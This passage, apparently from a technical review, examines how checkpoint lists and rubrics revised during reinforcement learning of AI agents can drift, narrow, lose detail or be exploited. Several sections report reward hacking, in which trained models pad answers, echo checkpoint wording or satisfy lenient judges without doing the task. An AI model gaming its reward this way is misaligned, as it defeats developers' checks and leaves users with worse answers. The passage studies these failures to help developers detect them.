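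Developers could adapt this to checkpoints by rescoring stored attempts. A success would count as a win if it gets full credit only under the new list, and as a loss if it does so only under the old one. Failed attempts would count the other way round, so that a new list couldn't pass by giving every attempt full credit. With 19 stored successes through the Contacts app and one through the dialler, switching to a dialler list would produce one win and 19 losses, so the new list would fail the test.

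Adding the dialler as a second route would produce one win and no losses. The addition would still fail Wang and colleagues' test at the common 5% level, which requires at least five wins without a loss. That seems too strict for an addition, because one genuine success proves the route works. It would make more sense to accept additions after one carefully checked success and to require stronger evidence for deleting or rewording a checkpoint.

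Rescoring 100 attempts of 12 steps each would take about 26 seconds per checkpoint list at the speed that Zheng and colleagues measured for their embedding matcher.

Developers can also test a revision by running the agent again. In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) shorten an agent's stored guidance after a success, repeat the task, and keep the shorter version only if the agent succeeds again. This suits text that the agent reads, but it doesn't test a checkpoint list used only for reward, because the agent never sees that list.

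Keeping old versions of a checkpoint list lets developers undo bad revisions. *WikiSkill* (2026), a system that revises agents' skills, logs each proposed change with its score and whether it was accepted, and returns to the last accepted version after a rejection. *SEPM* (2026), which stores procedures for teams of agents, also keeps superseded versions. It activates a revision only if the version being revised is still current, so two simultaneous revisions can't silently overwrite each other. Checkpoint lists take up little space, so developers could keep every version. The full history would also help them notice if revisions had gradually removed steps they wanted.

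Attempts made before a revision may need to be rescored. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so all eight attempts in a group need scores from the same checkpoint list. ADMIRE ensures this by revising first and scoring afterwards, and it doesn't reuse attempts from earlier rounds. A method that trains a progress model on stored attempts would have to relabel them after each revision. Otherwise, the same screen could have a label of 3/5 in one attempt and 2/4 in another.

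### Creating a contact from the dialler

In this example, the agent has always used the Contacts app, and the list has the usual five checkpoints. Then one attempt succeeds through the dialler. GPT-4o rates this route as more minimal and replaces the list with four checkpoints: "Type NUMBER on the keypad", "Tap Create contact", "Enter NAME" and "Save".

The alternative is to store both routes, score each attempt against each one, and use the higher score. If the training program added the scores instead, an agent could collect reward by starting both routes and finishing neither. The table shows the checkpoints reached in order, assuming a perfect matcher.

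| Attempt | Original list | Replaced list | Two routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts app, saves | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Contacts app, forgets to save | 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Dialler, saves | 0 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Dialler, forgets to save | 0 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

In the earlier group of eight ten-step successes, seven went through the Contacts app and one through the dialler. ADMIRE revises the checkpoint list before scoring, so it scores this same group with the new list. The advantages below use ADMIRE's reward formula and assume equal similarity for every match.

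| List | Key steps through Contacts | Key steps through the dialler | All other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Replaced | −0.2 | +4.4 | −0.2 |
| Two routes | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

Replacing the list strongly encourages the new route based on one attempt and mildly discourages everything in the other seven successes. Listing both routes encourages the key steps of each equally.

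Replacing the old route causes more trouble when the agent fails, because the checkpoint list changes at once but the agent's behavior changes slowly. Suppose every attempt in the next group fails, but one fills in the form through the Contacts app without saving. If the list keeps both routes, that attempt reaches four checkpoints and stands out from the rest. If the list has only the new route, the attempt reaches none and the group provides no signal.

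If the dialler route is better, replacing the old checkpoints will move the agent to it faster. A list that keeps both routes does not favour the better one, so it would go on rewarding a wasteful route that had succeeded once. A small penalty for each step would favour shorter routes without treating longer ones as wrong. Storing more routes also requires more comparisons at each step and creates more chances of a false match.

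A single list of checkpoints could work for both of these routes if it described states instead of actions: the new-contact form is open, the form contains the name, the form contains the number, and the phone has saved the contact. Both routes pass through all four states if the matcher accepts the name and number in either order. An agent that creates the contact with a direct function call never opens the form, so it would still need a separate list.

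## Rewriting criteria from failed as well as successful attempts

An agent can write a good research report without following a fixed series of steps. It may start with review articles or with original studies. A customer-service agent has to deal with problems in whatever order the customer raises them. For such tasks, developers use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge uses to score an attempt. An ordered checkpoint list is one kind of rubric, but the criteria for these tasks have no order. A rubric for a report on a new drug might ask whether the report covers the main side effects and whether the cited pages support its claims.

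Many of these tasks also lack a reliable outcome check, so there is no way to identify successful demonstrations. The writer model therefore reads every attempt and writes criteria about what went wrong as well as what went right.

### Criteria that every attempt passes

Unordered criteria avoid the problem with ADMIRE's pointer, since failing one criterion doesn't block credit for the others. But they become less useful for training as the agent improves. A criterion is saturated when every attempt in a group passes it. If it adds the same amount to every attempt's reward, it cancels out when GRPO compares the attempts, and the agent learns nothing from it.

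Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, found that fixed criteria can saturate long before agents master their tasks. They trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated environment where an agent writes Python code to operate nine apps, including a payment service and a music player. They had a model write 21 criteria from 720 attempts, then kept them fixed. By about step 25 of 100, the agents were passing roughly 95% of the criteria, but after training they still failed nearly a fifth of the test tasks.

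When all the responses in a group get the same score, that score is usually high. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined groups of responses with identical scores. Every response scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of these groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. Overly hard criteria are therefore rarely the reason that identical scores leave training without a signal.

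Saturation in one group doesn't prove that the agent has mastered a criterion. If an agent fails a criterion 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will still pass it 66% of the time. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of group size by drawing smaller samples from groups of eight. Samples of four wrongly suggested saturation in 13.2% of cases, and samples of six did so in 4.7%.

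### How DRACO writes and scores criteria

DRACO trains an agent without using outcomes at all. AppWorld does have tests that check whether the agent completed a task, but Gandhi and colleagues kept them out of DRACO's training to imitate tasks that have none. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is both the writer model and the judge. Each training step covers 16 tasks with six attempts at each, and every group of six goes through the same procedure:

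1. Propose: GPT-5.4 reads the instruction and writes up to 15 criteria.
2. Extend: it reads each attempt separately and adds up to ten criteria that the existing ones don't cover. The prompt tells it to prioritize what the attempt failed to do. If the attempt largely succeeded, GPT-5.4 must "look harder for the subtle shortfalls".
3. Merge: it combines all the proposals into one set of at most 24, removing duplicates and any criterion that it expects all six attempts to pass.
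4. Score: it marks each attempt on each criterion as a pass, a fail or not applicable.
5. Drop: the training program removes any criterion that none of the six attempts failed.
6. Credit: GPT-5.4 cites the steps responsible for each verdict, and the program uses these citations to divide the credit among the steps.

The reward for an attempt is:

R = (p − f) / (p + f)

Here p is the number of remaining criteria that the attempt passed, and f is the number it failed. Neither count includes criteria that don't apply. The reward ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 if no criteria apply.

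In one training task, the agent must accept all pending payment requests from the user's coworkers and friends. DRACO wrote the first three criteria in the table for this task. The fourth criterion and all the verdicts are invented.

| Criterion | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used contacts for eligibility | pass | pass | fail |
| Checks funding before approval | pass | fail | fail |
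| Approved all and only eligible requests | pass | pass | fail |
| Recovers from a failed payment | not applicable | pass | not applicable |
| Reward | 3/3 = 1 | (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 | −3/3 = −1 |

Attempts A and B both approved exactly the right requests. B gets half the reward because it didn't check the balance first, although the instruction doesn't ask for that.

GRPO then compares the rewards within the group, so training can reinforce a poor attempt if the others are worse on average. In one attempt that Gandhi and colleagues report, the agent passed two criteria and failed three, for a reward of −0.2. Training reinforced this attempt because the average reward of the others was even lower.

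Step credit decides which parts of the attempt to reinforce most. Each step has a quality, which is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the others. If the attempt scored above the group average, a step's weight w is its quality. If it scored below, w is 1 minus the quality, so the blame falls mainly on bad steps. Every token in step j then gets the advantage:

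aⱼ = A × N × wⱼ / (nⱼ × Σw)

Here A is the advantage of the whole attempt, N is the total number of tokens in its steps, nⱼ is the number in step j, and Σw is the sum of the weights. The formula redistributes the attempt's influence among its steps without changing the total. The table applies the formula to the real attempt with a reward of −0.2.

| Step | Passes | Fails | Quality | Share of the credit |
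|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 (average) | 14% |

The first two steps get three times as much credit as steps 4 and 6, but their perfect quality comes from a single broad criterion that cites six of the seven steps. Relying on one criterion is typical, since the median step has only one citation. One doubtful verdict can therefore decide whether training reinforces a step.

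### DRACO's results on AppWorld

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 90 tasks. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the model completed. The harder set includes apps that the agent didn't encounter in training.

| Training | Ordinary set (168 tasks) | Harder set (417 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| Outcome reward | 80.0 | 59.9 |
| Static rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 |
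| Static rubric with step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 |
| Dynamic rubric | 82.1 | 59.3 |
| Dynamic rubric with step credit (full DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 |

Rewriting the criteria had very little effect on its own. It added one point on the ordinary set, or fewer than two tasks, which is less than the variation between checkpoints saved late in the same training run. On the harder set, the agent with the dynamic rubric scored 1.2 points lower than the one with the static rubric.

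The dynamic rubric and step credit together gained 4.2 points on the ordinary set, or about seven tasks. They gained only one point on the harder set, where the agent trained on the static rubric was slightly more consistent, solving 45.6% of the tasks in all three test runs, compared with 43.9% for full DRACO. Gandhi and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs, so it is unclear how much of any difference is due to chance.

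The combination probably helps because step credit needs attempts that pass some criteria and fail others. If an attempt passes every criterion, its steps all have the same quality and there is no credit to redistribute. Late in training, every step received the same credit in 91.9% of attempts under the static rubric, compared with 56.5% under the dynamic one.

Step credit also changes how much influence long steps have in training. Gandhi and colleagues describe the update for unanimous verdicts as ordinary GRPO, but their formula usually still gives long and short steps the same total influence, whereas ordinary GRPO gives long steps more. This change could account for some of the benefit, but probably only a small part, because step credit did little under the static rubric, adding 0.8 points on the ordinary set and losing 1.1 on the harder one.

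The comparison with the static rubric has another weakness, because that rubric differs from DRACO's in how specific its criteria are as well as in whether they change. The 21 static criteria had to suit all 90 training tasks, while 84.4% of DRACO's criteria each applied to only one task. Gandhi and colleagues didn't test a rubric written once for each task and then left unchanged, which would have separated the two effects.

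DRACO also beat outcome reward by 5.3 points on the ordinary set, but this doesn't show that outcome checks are unnecessary. GPT-5.4 comments on the details of every attempt, which gives the agent far more information than a single outcome score and costs about $1,600 per training run. With an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, DRACO raised success from 35.7% to 62.9%, but SALT, which uses real outcomes to credit individual steps, reached 66.2%.

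### Three other ways to revise a rubric

DRACO builds a new rubric every time it trains on a task. RARE (Tian and colleagues) edits an existing rubric, and RACE (Chen and colleagues) trains the model that writes the rubric. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) keeps a permanent set of criteria and adds temporary ones.

| System | What triggers a change | What stays constant | Gain over a static rubric |
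|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Every training step | The initial criteria, based on a web search | Up to 2 points |
| RARE | All eight outputs get full marks on a criterion | The number of criteria, their maximum scores and all unsaturated criteria | 3.8 points |
| RACE | Too many groups have high, nearly equal scores | The judge, and stored pairs of responses with their old ranking | 2.0 points over rubrics from GPT-4.1 |

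The gains come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which system is best.

**DR Tulu** is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a report with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes permanent criteria for each question using the results of an automated search. At every training step, GPT-4.1 also compares DR Tulu's reports and search results to write new criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths or useful facts that only some reports contain, and negative criteria describe faults, such as copying a source word for word to improve the citation score.

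Searching makes the criteria more concrete. "The response should discuss benchmarks" is easy to satisfy with a vague remark, while "the response should mention benchmarks A and B" requires particular facts. Only 22% of criteria written without a search contained specific claims of this kind, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of the later ones. After 500 training steps with static rubrics, the average score across four benchmarks was 56.7 with search-based criteria, 55.6 with criteria written without a search, and 54.8 with a single general rubric, barely above the starting model's 54.7.

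To keep the list short, the training program removes any temporary criterion on which all the reports get the same score, then keeps the remaining criteria whose scores have the largest standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail criterion, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of reports that pass. This is 0.5 when half the reports pass and 0.33 when seven out of eight do. The rule therefore favours common differences in quality over rare errors, even when a rare error is more serious.

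The temporary criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points, and the advantage grew as training continued. However, Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward did not always perform best on outside benchmarks, so a rising rubric score is weak evidence of a better report.

**RARE** changes as little as possible. Tian and colleagues tested it mainly on video scripts, where each request starts with three to eight criteria. GPT-5.4 may replace criteria on which all eight scripts get full marks, up to three at a time. Each new criterion has the same maximum score as the old one, and the judge scores the same eight scripts on it. The other criteria keep their scores.

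In one case, all eight scripts included the elements the user had asked for, so the old criterion scored them equally. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its earlier clues. One script kept full marks because its final reveal explained them. Another got zero because it described its ghost as a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

RARE scored 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for a static rubric written separately for each request. This comparison is a fairer test of revision than DRACO's, because both rubrics are specific to the request and start out the same. Tian and colleagues also ran each version four times. The best static rubric in the study, which was shared by all scripts of the same type, scored 72.8, three points below RARE.

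GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also scored the final scripts, which could favour RARE. But five students who compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing their source also preferred RARE, by 38 pairs to 13, with no clear winner in the other nine. Tian and colleagues' adaptation of DR Tulu's method to the same task scored 70.4, below the static rubrics. That result may not apply to research reports, where DR Tulu's criteria can draw on search results.

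Criteria that targeted flaws worked best, leading to a score of 75.8, compared with 74.0 for criteria that described desired qualities and 74.6 for a mixture. Even so, about a quarter of the new flaw criteria that Tian and colleagues tracked had saturated again by the second pass through the training data.

**RACE** uses one 8-billion-parameter model to answer prompts and write the rubrics, and a smaller model with fixed parameters as the judge. When the scores in a group of responses are too similar, the training program checks whether the responses are nearly identical too. If so, it ignores the group. Otherwise, it stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and the gap between their scores.

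Once the smoothed share of groups with high, nearly equal scores passes a threshold, which starts at 40%, the model switches to learning to write better rubrics. It earns a reward when a new rubric separates a stored pair in the same direction as the old one:

reward = new gap / max(old gap, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

The reward is 0.8 if the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.04, and −0.8 if the new rubric reverses the ranking by the same amount. When its rubrics stop improving, the model goes back to learning to answer prompts.

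This reward assumes that the old ranking was right, although it came from a rubric that barely separated the responses. A new rubric that correctly reverses a mistaken ranking would lose reward. Because of the upper limit, a rubric also gains nothing by separating a pair more clearly than the old one did, once the gap is at least 0.05.

RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. With static rubrics, the average was 71.0 when GPT-4.1 wrote them and 70.1 when an untrained copy of RACE's own model did. Replacing the trigger for revisions with a fixed schedule reduced the average to 71.3, so the timing of revisions appears to matter. Chen and colleagues tested only single responses, so the results may not carry over to agents that act over many steps.

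### Current mistakes and lasting requirements

Criteria written from failures are useful in training because they describe what the agent is currently doing wrong, but they are less reliable as a description of the task. For example, checking the balance before approving a payment may prevent errors, but an agent can complete the task without it. DRACO's reward gives every criterion equal weight, so an agent that skips this check loses as much reward as one that pays the wrong person.

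Shao and colleagues saw a clearer example when they trained a model on a single request for a survey paper. Some of its answers contained Python code, a known quirk of the Qwen models. GPT-4.1 wrote negative criteria for irrelevant code, which the initial criterion had not covered, and the code became less common. The correction was useful, but a person listing the requirements of a survey paper would be unlikely to include "contains no Python code", and the criterion would be pointless for a model that doesn't add code to such answers.

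DRACO's prompt increases the risk by requiring the model to identify shortfalls even in attempts that largely succeeded. Some of these will be real defects, but others may be matters of taste. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent signal to check whether the criteria describe the task faithfully.

Requirements can also disappear from a rubric because the agent already meets them. If every attempt at the contact task saves the contact, DRACO drops "Save" from the rubric for that group, although saving is essential. The criterion can return if the agent starts forgetting to save, because DRACO builds a new rubric for each group. DRACO's agent still kept most of the general good habits. Its attempts passed 91.3% of the 21 static criteria, compared with about 95% for agents trained on those criteria.

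The loss can last longer in RARE, which keeps using the replacement. Tian and colleagues tested new scripts against the criteria that RARE had replaced. At the time of replacement, all eight scripts in every group fully met those criteria. All eight did so in only 56.0% of groups at the end of the first pass through the data, and in 66.3% at the end of training. The share of individual scripts that fully met them was 86.6% after the first pass and 90.4% at the end of training.

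Part of this drop would have happened even if the agent hadn't changed, because RARE replaces a criterion just after eight good results in a row. The study doesn't include the same test for agents trained on static rubrics, so it can't show how much the agent forgot. Developers could reduce the risk of forgetting by moving saturated criteria to a separate list and testing the agent against it from time to time.

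A changing rubric also makes the pass rate misleading as a measure of progress. DRACO's agent solved more tasks than the agents with static rubrics, even though it passed an average of 74.2% of its own criteria during training and they passed about 95% of theirs.

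## How revised checkpoints drift or become biased

A specification drifts when revisions gradually move it away from what its users wanted. Each revision may look reasonable by itself, so developers can miss the problem until many small changes have added up. Revisions can remove steps that users want, limit the checkpoints to one way of completing the task, or gradually make them less detailed. They can also build on attempts that exploit the criteria, and they make scores from different versions hard to compare.

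Researchers have measured loss of detail and exploitation of criteria, but mostly in systems without checkpoint lists. The argument that revision loses wanted steps, narrows routes and confuses scores is based mainly on how ADMIRE and similar systems work.

### Losing steps that the outcome check ignores

Suppose an agent must text an address to Sofia Lopez, and the phone has two contacts with that name. One agent confirms the recipient's number before sending the message, while another picks a contact without checking and happens to be right. The outcome check only tests whether the message is in the phone's records, so both attempts pass, and the second is one step shorter.

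Zheng and colleagues' revision prompt allows changes that make a list "more minimal". By that standard, removing the confirmation checkpoint improves the list. If each revision drops this checkpoint with probability 0.05, it survives twenty revisions with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. ADMIRE's instruction to keep the current list by default should lower the probability of a drop, but it doesn't remove the pressure towards shorter lists. At 0.01 per revision, the checkpoint survives twenty revisions 82% of the time and a hundred revisions 37% of the time. Both per-revision probabilities are assumed for illustration.

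The checkpoint can return only if a later success includes the confirmation and GPT-4o adds it back. Training makes that less likely because a step that is no longer on the list earns no checkpoint reward, and when all eight attempts in a group succeed, ADMIRE discourages every step that reaches no checkpoint. The agent may then stop confirming recipients, so GPT-4o would have no successful example from which to restore the checkpoint. If a revision drops the checkpoint with probability 0.05 when it is present and restores it with probability 0.01 when it is absent, the long-run share of versions that include it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or 17%.

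Zheng and colleagues' human ratings don't show whether this happens. Raters gave the lists saved at the end of training an average of 4.42 out of 5, and 87.7% of the lists got a 4 or 5. But the raters didn't compare these lists with earlier versions, so they couldn't see what had been removed. The top grade also requires a list without redundancy, and a rater could easily consider a confirmation redundant.

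*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "brevity bias" in systems that revise prompts. It cites a study in which repeatedly optimizing prompts for writing software tests kept producing nearly identical, generic instructions that left out specialist detail. This supports the idea that repeated revision favours short text, but it doesn't show how often a checkpoint list loses a safety step.

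The success rate won't reveal the loss, because the outcome check never tested the step. Developers have to compare versions of the list and look for checkpoints that disappeared while success stayed the same. They can also prevent the loss by putting required steps in a separate list that the writer model can't edit. DR Tulu (Shao et al.) similarly keeps its initial criteria throughout training. Its main comparison removes only the temporary criteria, so it doesn't show how much the permanent ones help. A model also wrote the permanent criteria, so freezing them would preserve only the requirements it included.

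### Narrowing to one route

If a checkpoint list describes only the Contacts app, an agent that creates a contact through the dialler gets less reward. Training then makes the dialler route rarer, so the next successful attempt that GPT-4o reads is more likely to have gone through the Contacts app. That attempt gives GPT-4o no basis for changing the list, and the dialler route continues to get less reward.

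Suppose 20% of successes use the dialler and each round of training reduces the odds of using it by a fifth. After ten rounds, only 2.6% of successes use it, and the chance that a group of eight successes includes at least one dialler attempt falls from 83% to 19%. Even when a group includes a dialler attempt, ADMIRE's training program passes only one of the eight successes to GPT-4o and may choose one that didn't use the dialler.

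Some narrowing is desirable, since a good agent should use the dialler route less if it is slower or fails more often. But ADMIRE can also suppress a route that works equally well, just because the agent found the other one first. The agent then has no practised alternative if an app update breaks the favoured route.

Frequent checkpoint hits don't rule this out, because an agent that has learned to follow the list will also hit its checkpoints often. Developers could instead track the share of successes that use each route, which Zheng and colleagues don't report, or look for stored dialler attempts that no longer receive full credit after a revision.

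*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable effect in written notes. In the study, a language model repeatedly condensed its experience of puzzles into lessons for later use. When all the puzzles came from one strategy family, the lessons still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations from the same family. The researchers chose the narrow set of puzzles themselves, whereas in ADMIRE the agent's own training would narrow the range of successes.

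Keeping the outcome reward dominant limits the harm in groups that include failures. It doesn't help when every attempt succeeds, because the small weight on the checkpoint reward cancels out. Developers could turn the checkpoint reward off for those groups. This would remove some pressure towards efficient routes, but it would also stop the checkpoint list from making one successful route look worse than another.

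### Wearing away detail by rewriting

Zhang, Hu and colleagues called a sudden loss of information during rewriting "context collapse". They studied Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a language model keeps notes for an agent and rewrites all of them at each update. On AppWorld, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without any notes. This single case doesn't show how often collapse happens.

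The ACE system stores notes as separate numbered items and counts how often each one helped or misled the agent. A language model writes only the new items, and an ordinary program merges them into the collection and removes near-duplicates. With these itemized updates, the agent completed 128 of 168 AppWorld test tasks. It completed 113 without them, and 107 with no notes.

Itemized notes also remained useful after some bad revisions. On a test of labelling figures in financial documents, accuracy was 78.3% with normal updates and 76.1% when a model deliberately added harmful advice at every fifth update. Accuracy fell below the 70.7% achieved without notes only when harmful advice was added at every update.

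Later experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues separate the effect of rewriting notes from the quality of the source material. They chose 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without notes. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few examples. GPT-5.4 then wrote notes with access to the correct solutions. When it read all the solutions in a single update, it solved all 19 puzzles, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. When it updated the notes after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round. The material was the same, so the update schedule caused the difference.

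In ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten. Accuracy without notes was 58.5%, but this comparison is less reliable than the one between passes because Zhang, Lin and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve without notes.

They also changed what the model could see and do during an update. The table shows the resulting accuracy of GPT-5.4 on the puzzles.

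| Update method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Edits existing notes (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original attempts and writes no notes | 76.6% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues call editing the most damaging part. Forbidding edits while still allowing deletions raised accuracy by 20.8 points, but hiding the old notes from a model that could only add new ones raised it by 20 points. Building on earlier notes therefore seems to do about as much harm as editing them. ADMIRE's writer model, GPT-4o, does both, since it reads the current list and can replace all of it.

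Stronger models have the same problem. Four coding agents that managed their own notes improved at first, but by step 400 they had fallen 10 to 22 points from their peaks. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80%, and then fell to 68%. Measuring from the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the decline, but GPT-5.5 also finished 10 points below its score without notes. In a further test of seven published note-keeping methods, ACE, which updates its notes item by item, also fell from its peak in at least one setting, so itemized updates reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

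These results don't transfer directly to checkpoints, because an agent reads its notes while it works, but ADMIRE uses its checkpoint list only for scoring. A five-line list also has far less text to lose. The damage is likely to be smaller and harder to notice. For example, a revision might replace "Enter NAME" and "Enter NUMBER" with "Fill in the form", and a lenient matcher would then give full credit to an agent that entered only the name. Warning signs include fewer checkpoints, vaguer wording and more credit for stored attempts that failed.

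The experiments support ADMIRE's instruction to keep the current list by default. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues let the model choose whether to condense its experience, it mostly kept the original attempts, and it generally solved more puzzles than when they forced it to condense every time. Developers who keep their successful demonstrations can also change one checkpoint at a time, and occasionally have the writer model produce a fresh list from all the stored successes at once, without seeing the current list. Any checkpoint that appears in only one of the two lists is worth reviewing.

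### Exploiting the criteria

An agent can exploit criteria even when they never change, and the clearest experiments on such exploitation used fixed rubrics. These experiments matter for revision because a writer model that revises a rubric during training reads the kind of output that exploiting agents produce.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. One judge scored the answers during training. Afterwards, three stronger models from different companies scored them on the same criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected.

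With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of apparent new progress that was false rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but they found a similar rise with two larger agents when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

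The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer implied or left out.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a related claim or a mention of the right topic instead of the specific claim.

Revision could make the errors with multi-part criteria more common. When shortening a list, a writer model may merge "Enter NAME" and "Enter NUMBER" into "Enter NAME and NUMBER", which is easier to pass by doing only half of it. This is an inference from the error pattern, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't revise their rubrics.

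A better judge doesn't help when the rubric leaves out something important. The three outside models compared answers to medical questions from before and after training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for errors or things to avoid.

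*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger gap. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on criteria of the same kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

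The paper attributes much of the damage to adding up separate criteria, because an answer can make up for a missing decision with easy extras. Before any training, the original model's answers to 300 cases were edited to measure how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

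Its remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only when an answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group has two easy criteria that the agent meets 90% of the time and a hard one that it meets 30% of the time, independently of each other. If each criterion earns a third of the reward, raising any of these rates by ten points adds 0.033. If the agent must meet all three, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243. Raising the rate for one easy criterion to 100% then adds only 0.027, while raising the rate for the hard one to 40% adds 0.081.

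With such groups and an added condition that voids a group's credit for serious faults, the trained model scored 36.8 instead of 26.0 on the doctors' criteria, and its ordinary rubric score rose to 35.0. It still did much worse on the doctors' criteria than the untrained model. Grouping checkpoints also removes partial credit, which was the reason for having them. If an agent gets credit only after entering the name, entering the number and saving, an attempt that fills in the form without saving earns nothing.

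Not every rubric leads to worse answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two model judges that didn't see the rubrics preferred the original model to the trained one for medicine, but preferred the trained models for writing and general dialogue. On science, one judge preferred the original model in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%. This disagreement suggests that judging without a rubric is also an imperfect measure of quality.

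Revision can correct an exploit once the writer model detects it, as DR Tulu does with its negative criteria for copied text. But revision can also turn an exploit into a requirement if the writer model treats a long list of plausible facts as a strength and adds criteria that require them. Revision also changes the balance of a rubric. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that total rubric scores can rise while scores for particular aspects of quality fall, because the agent favours the aspects that many criteria cover. If each revision adds criteria about the latest fault, those criteria could dominate the reward.

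ADMIRE is less exposed because GPT-4o revises a checkpoint list only from attempts that passed the outcome check, although some of those successes may be lucky or false. If the matcher relies on the agent's descriptions of its actions, the agent could still raise its reward on failed attempts by using the list's wording in those descriptions.

The best warning sign is a growing gap between the training score and an independent one. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers to unfamiliar questions. It tracks the difference in their scores and the share of criteria credited by the training judge that the stronger judge rejects. Its remedy, summarized in *RubricArmor* (2026), is to leave out a random subset of criteria at every step so that the agent never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor*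 repairs faulty criteria before training starts, so developers could use both methods.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign of when to stop training that doesn't need an outside judge. They had the agent write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the agent learned what the rubric asked for, and was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the outside models' scores peaked. The weak judge's scores couldn't show when to stop, because they kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

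### Comparing scores across versions

When the agent and the checkpoint list change together, a higher score may mean that the agent improved or that the list became easier. Suppose an early agent creates the contact in 60% of attempts and forgets to save it in the other 40%. A later agent saves it in 40% of attempts, but a faulty revision has since removed "Save" from the list. The table shows the average share of checkpoints that each agent reaches.

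| Agent | Success rate | Original five checkpoints | Revised four checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 92% | 100% |
| Later | 40% | 88% | 100% |

A chart of training progress would show an increase from 92% to 100%, although the agent had become worse. Rescoring the later agent with the original list separates the two effects. If S(a, M) is the average score of agent a on list M, then:

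S(a₂, M₂) − S(a₁, M₁) = [S(a₂, M₁) − S(a₁, M₁)] + [S(a₂, M₂) − S(a₂, M₁)]

The first bracket is the agent's change in score on the old list, and the second is the effect of the new list on the later agent's score. Here they are −4 and +12 points, which add up to the reported gain of 8. The split can depend on the list used to measure the agent's change. On the new list, that change is zero because both agents reach all four checkpoints. Developers should look at scores on both lists.

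The problem affects decisions that depend on scores from different times, such as when to stop training or which saved version of the agent to release.

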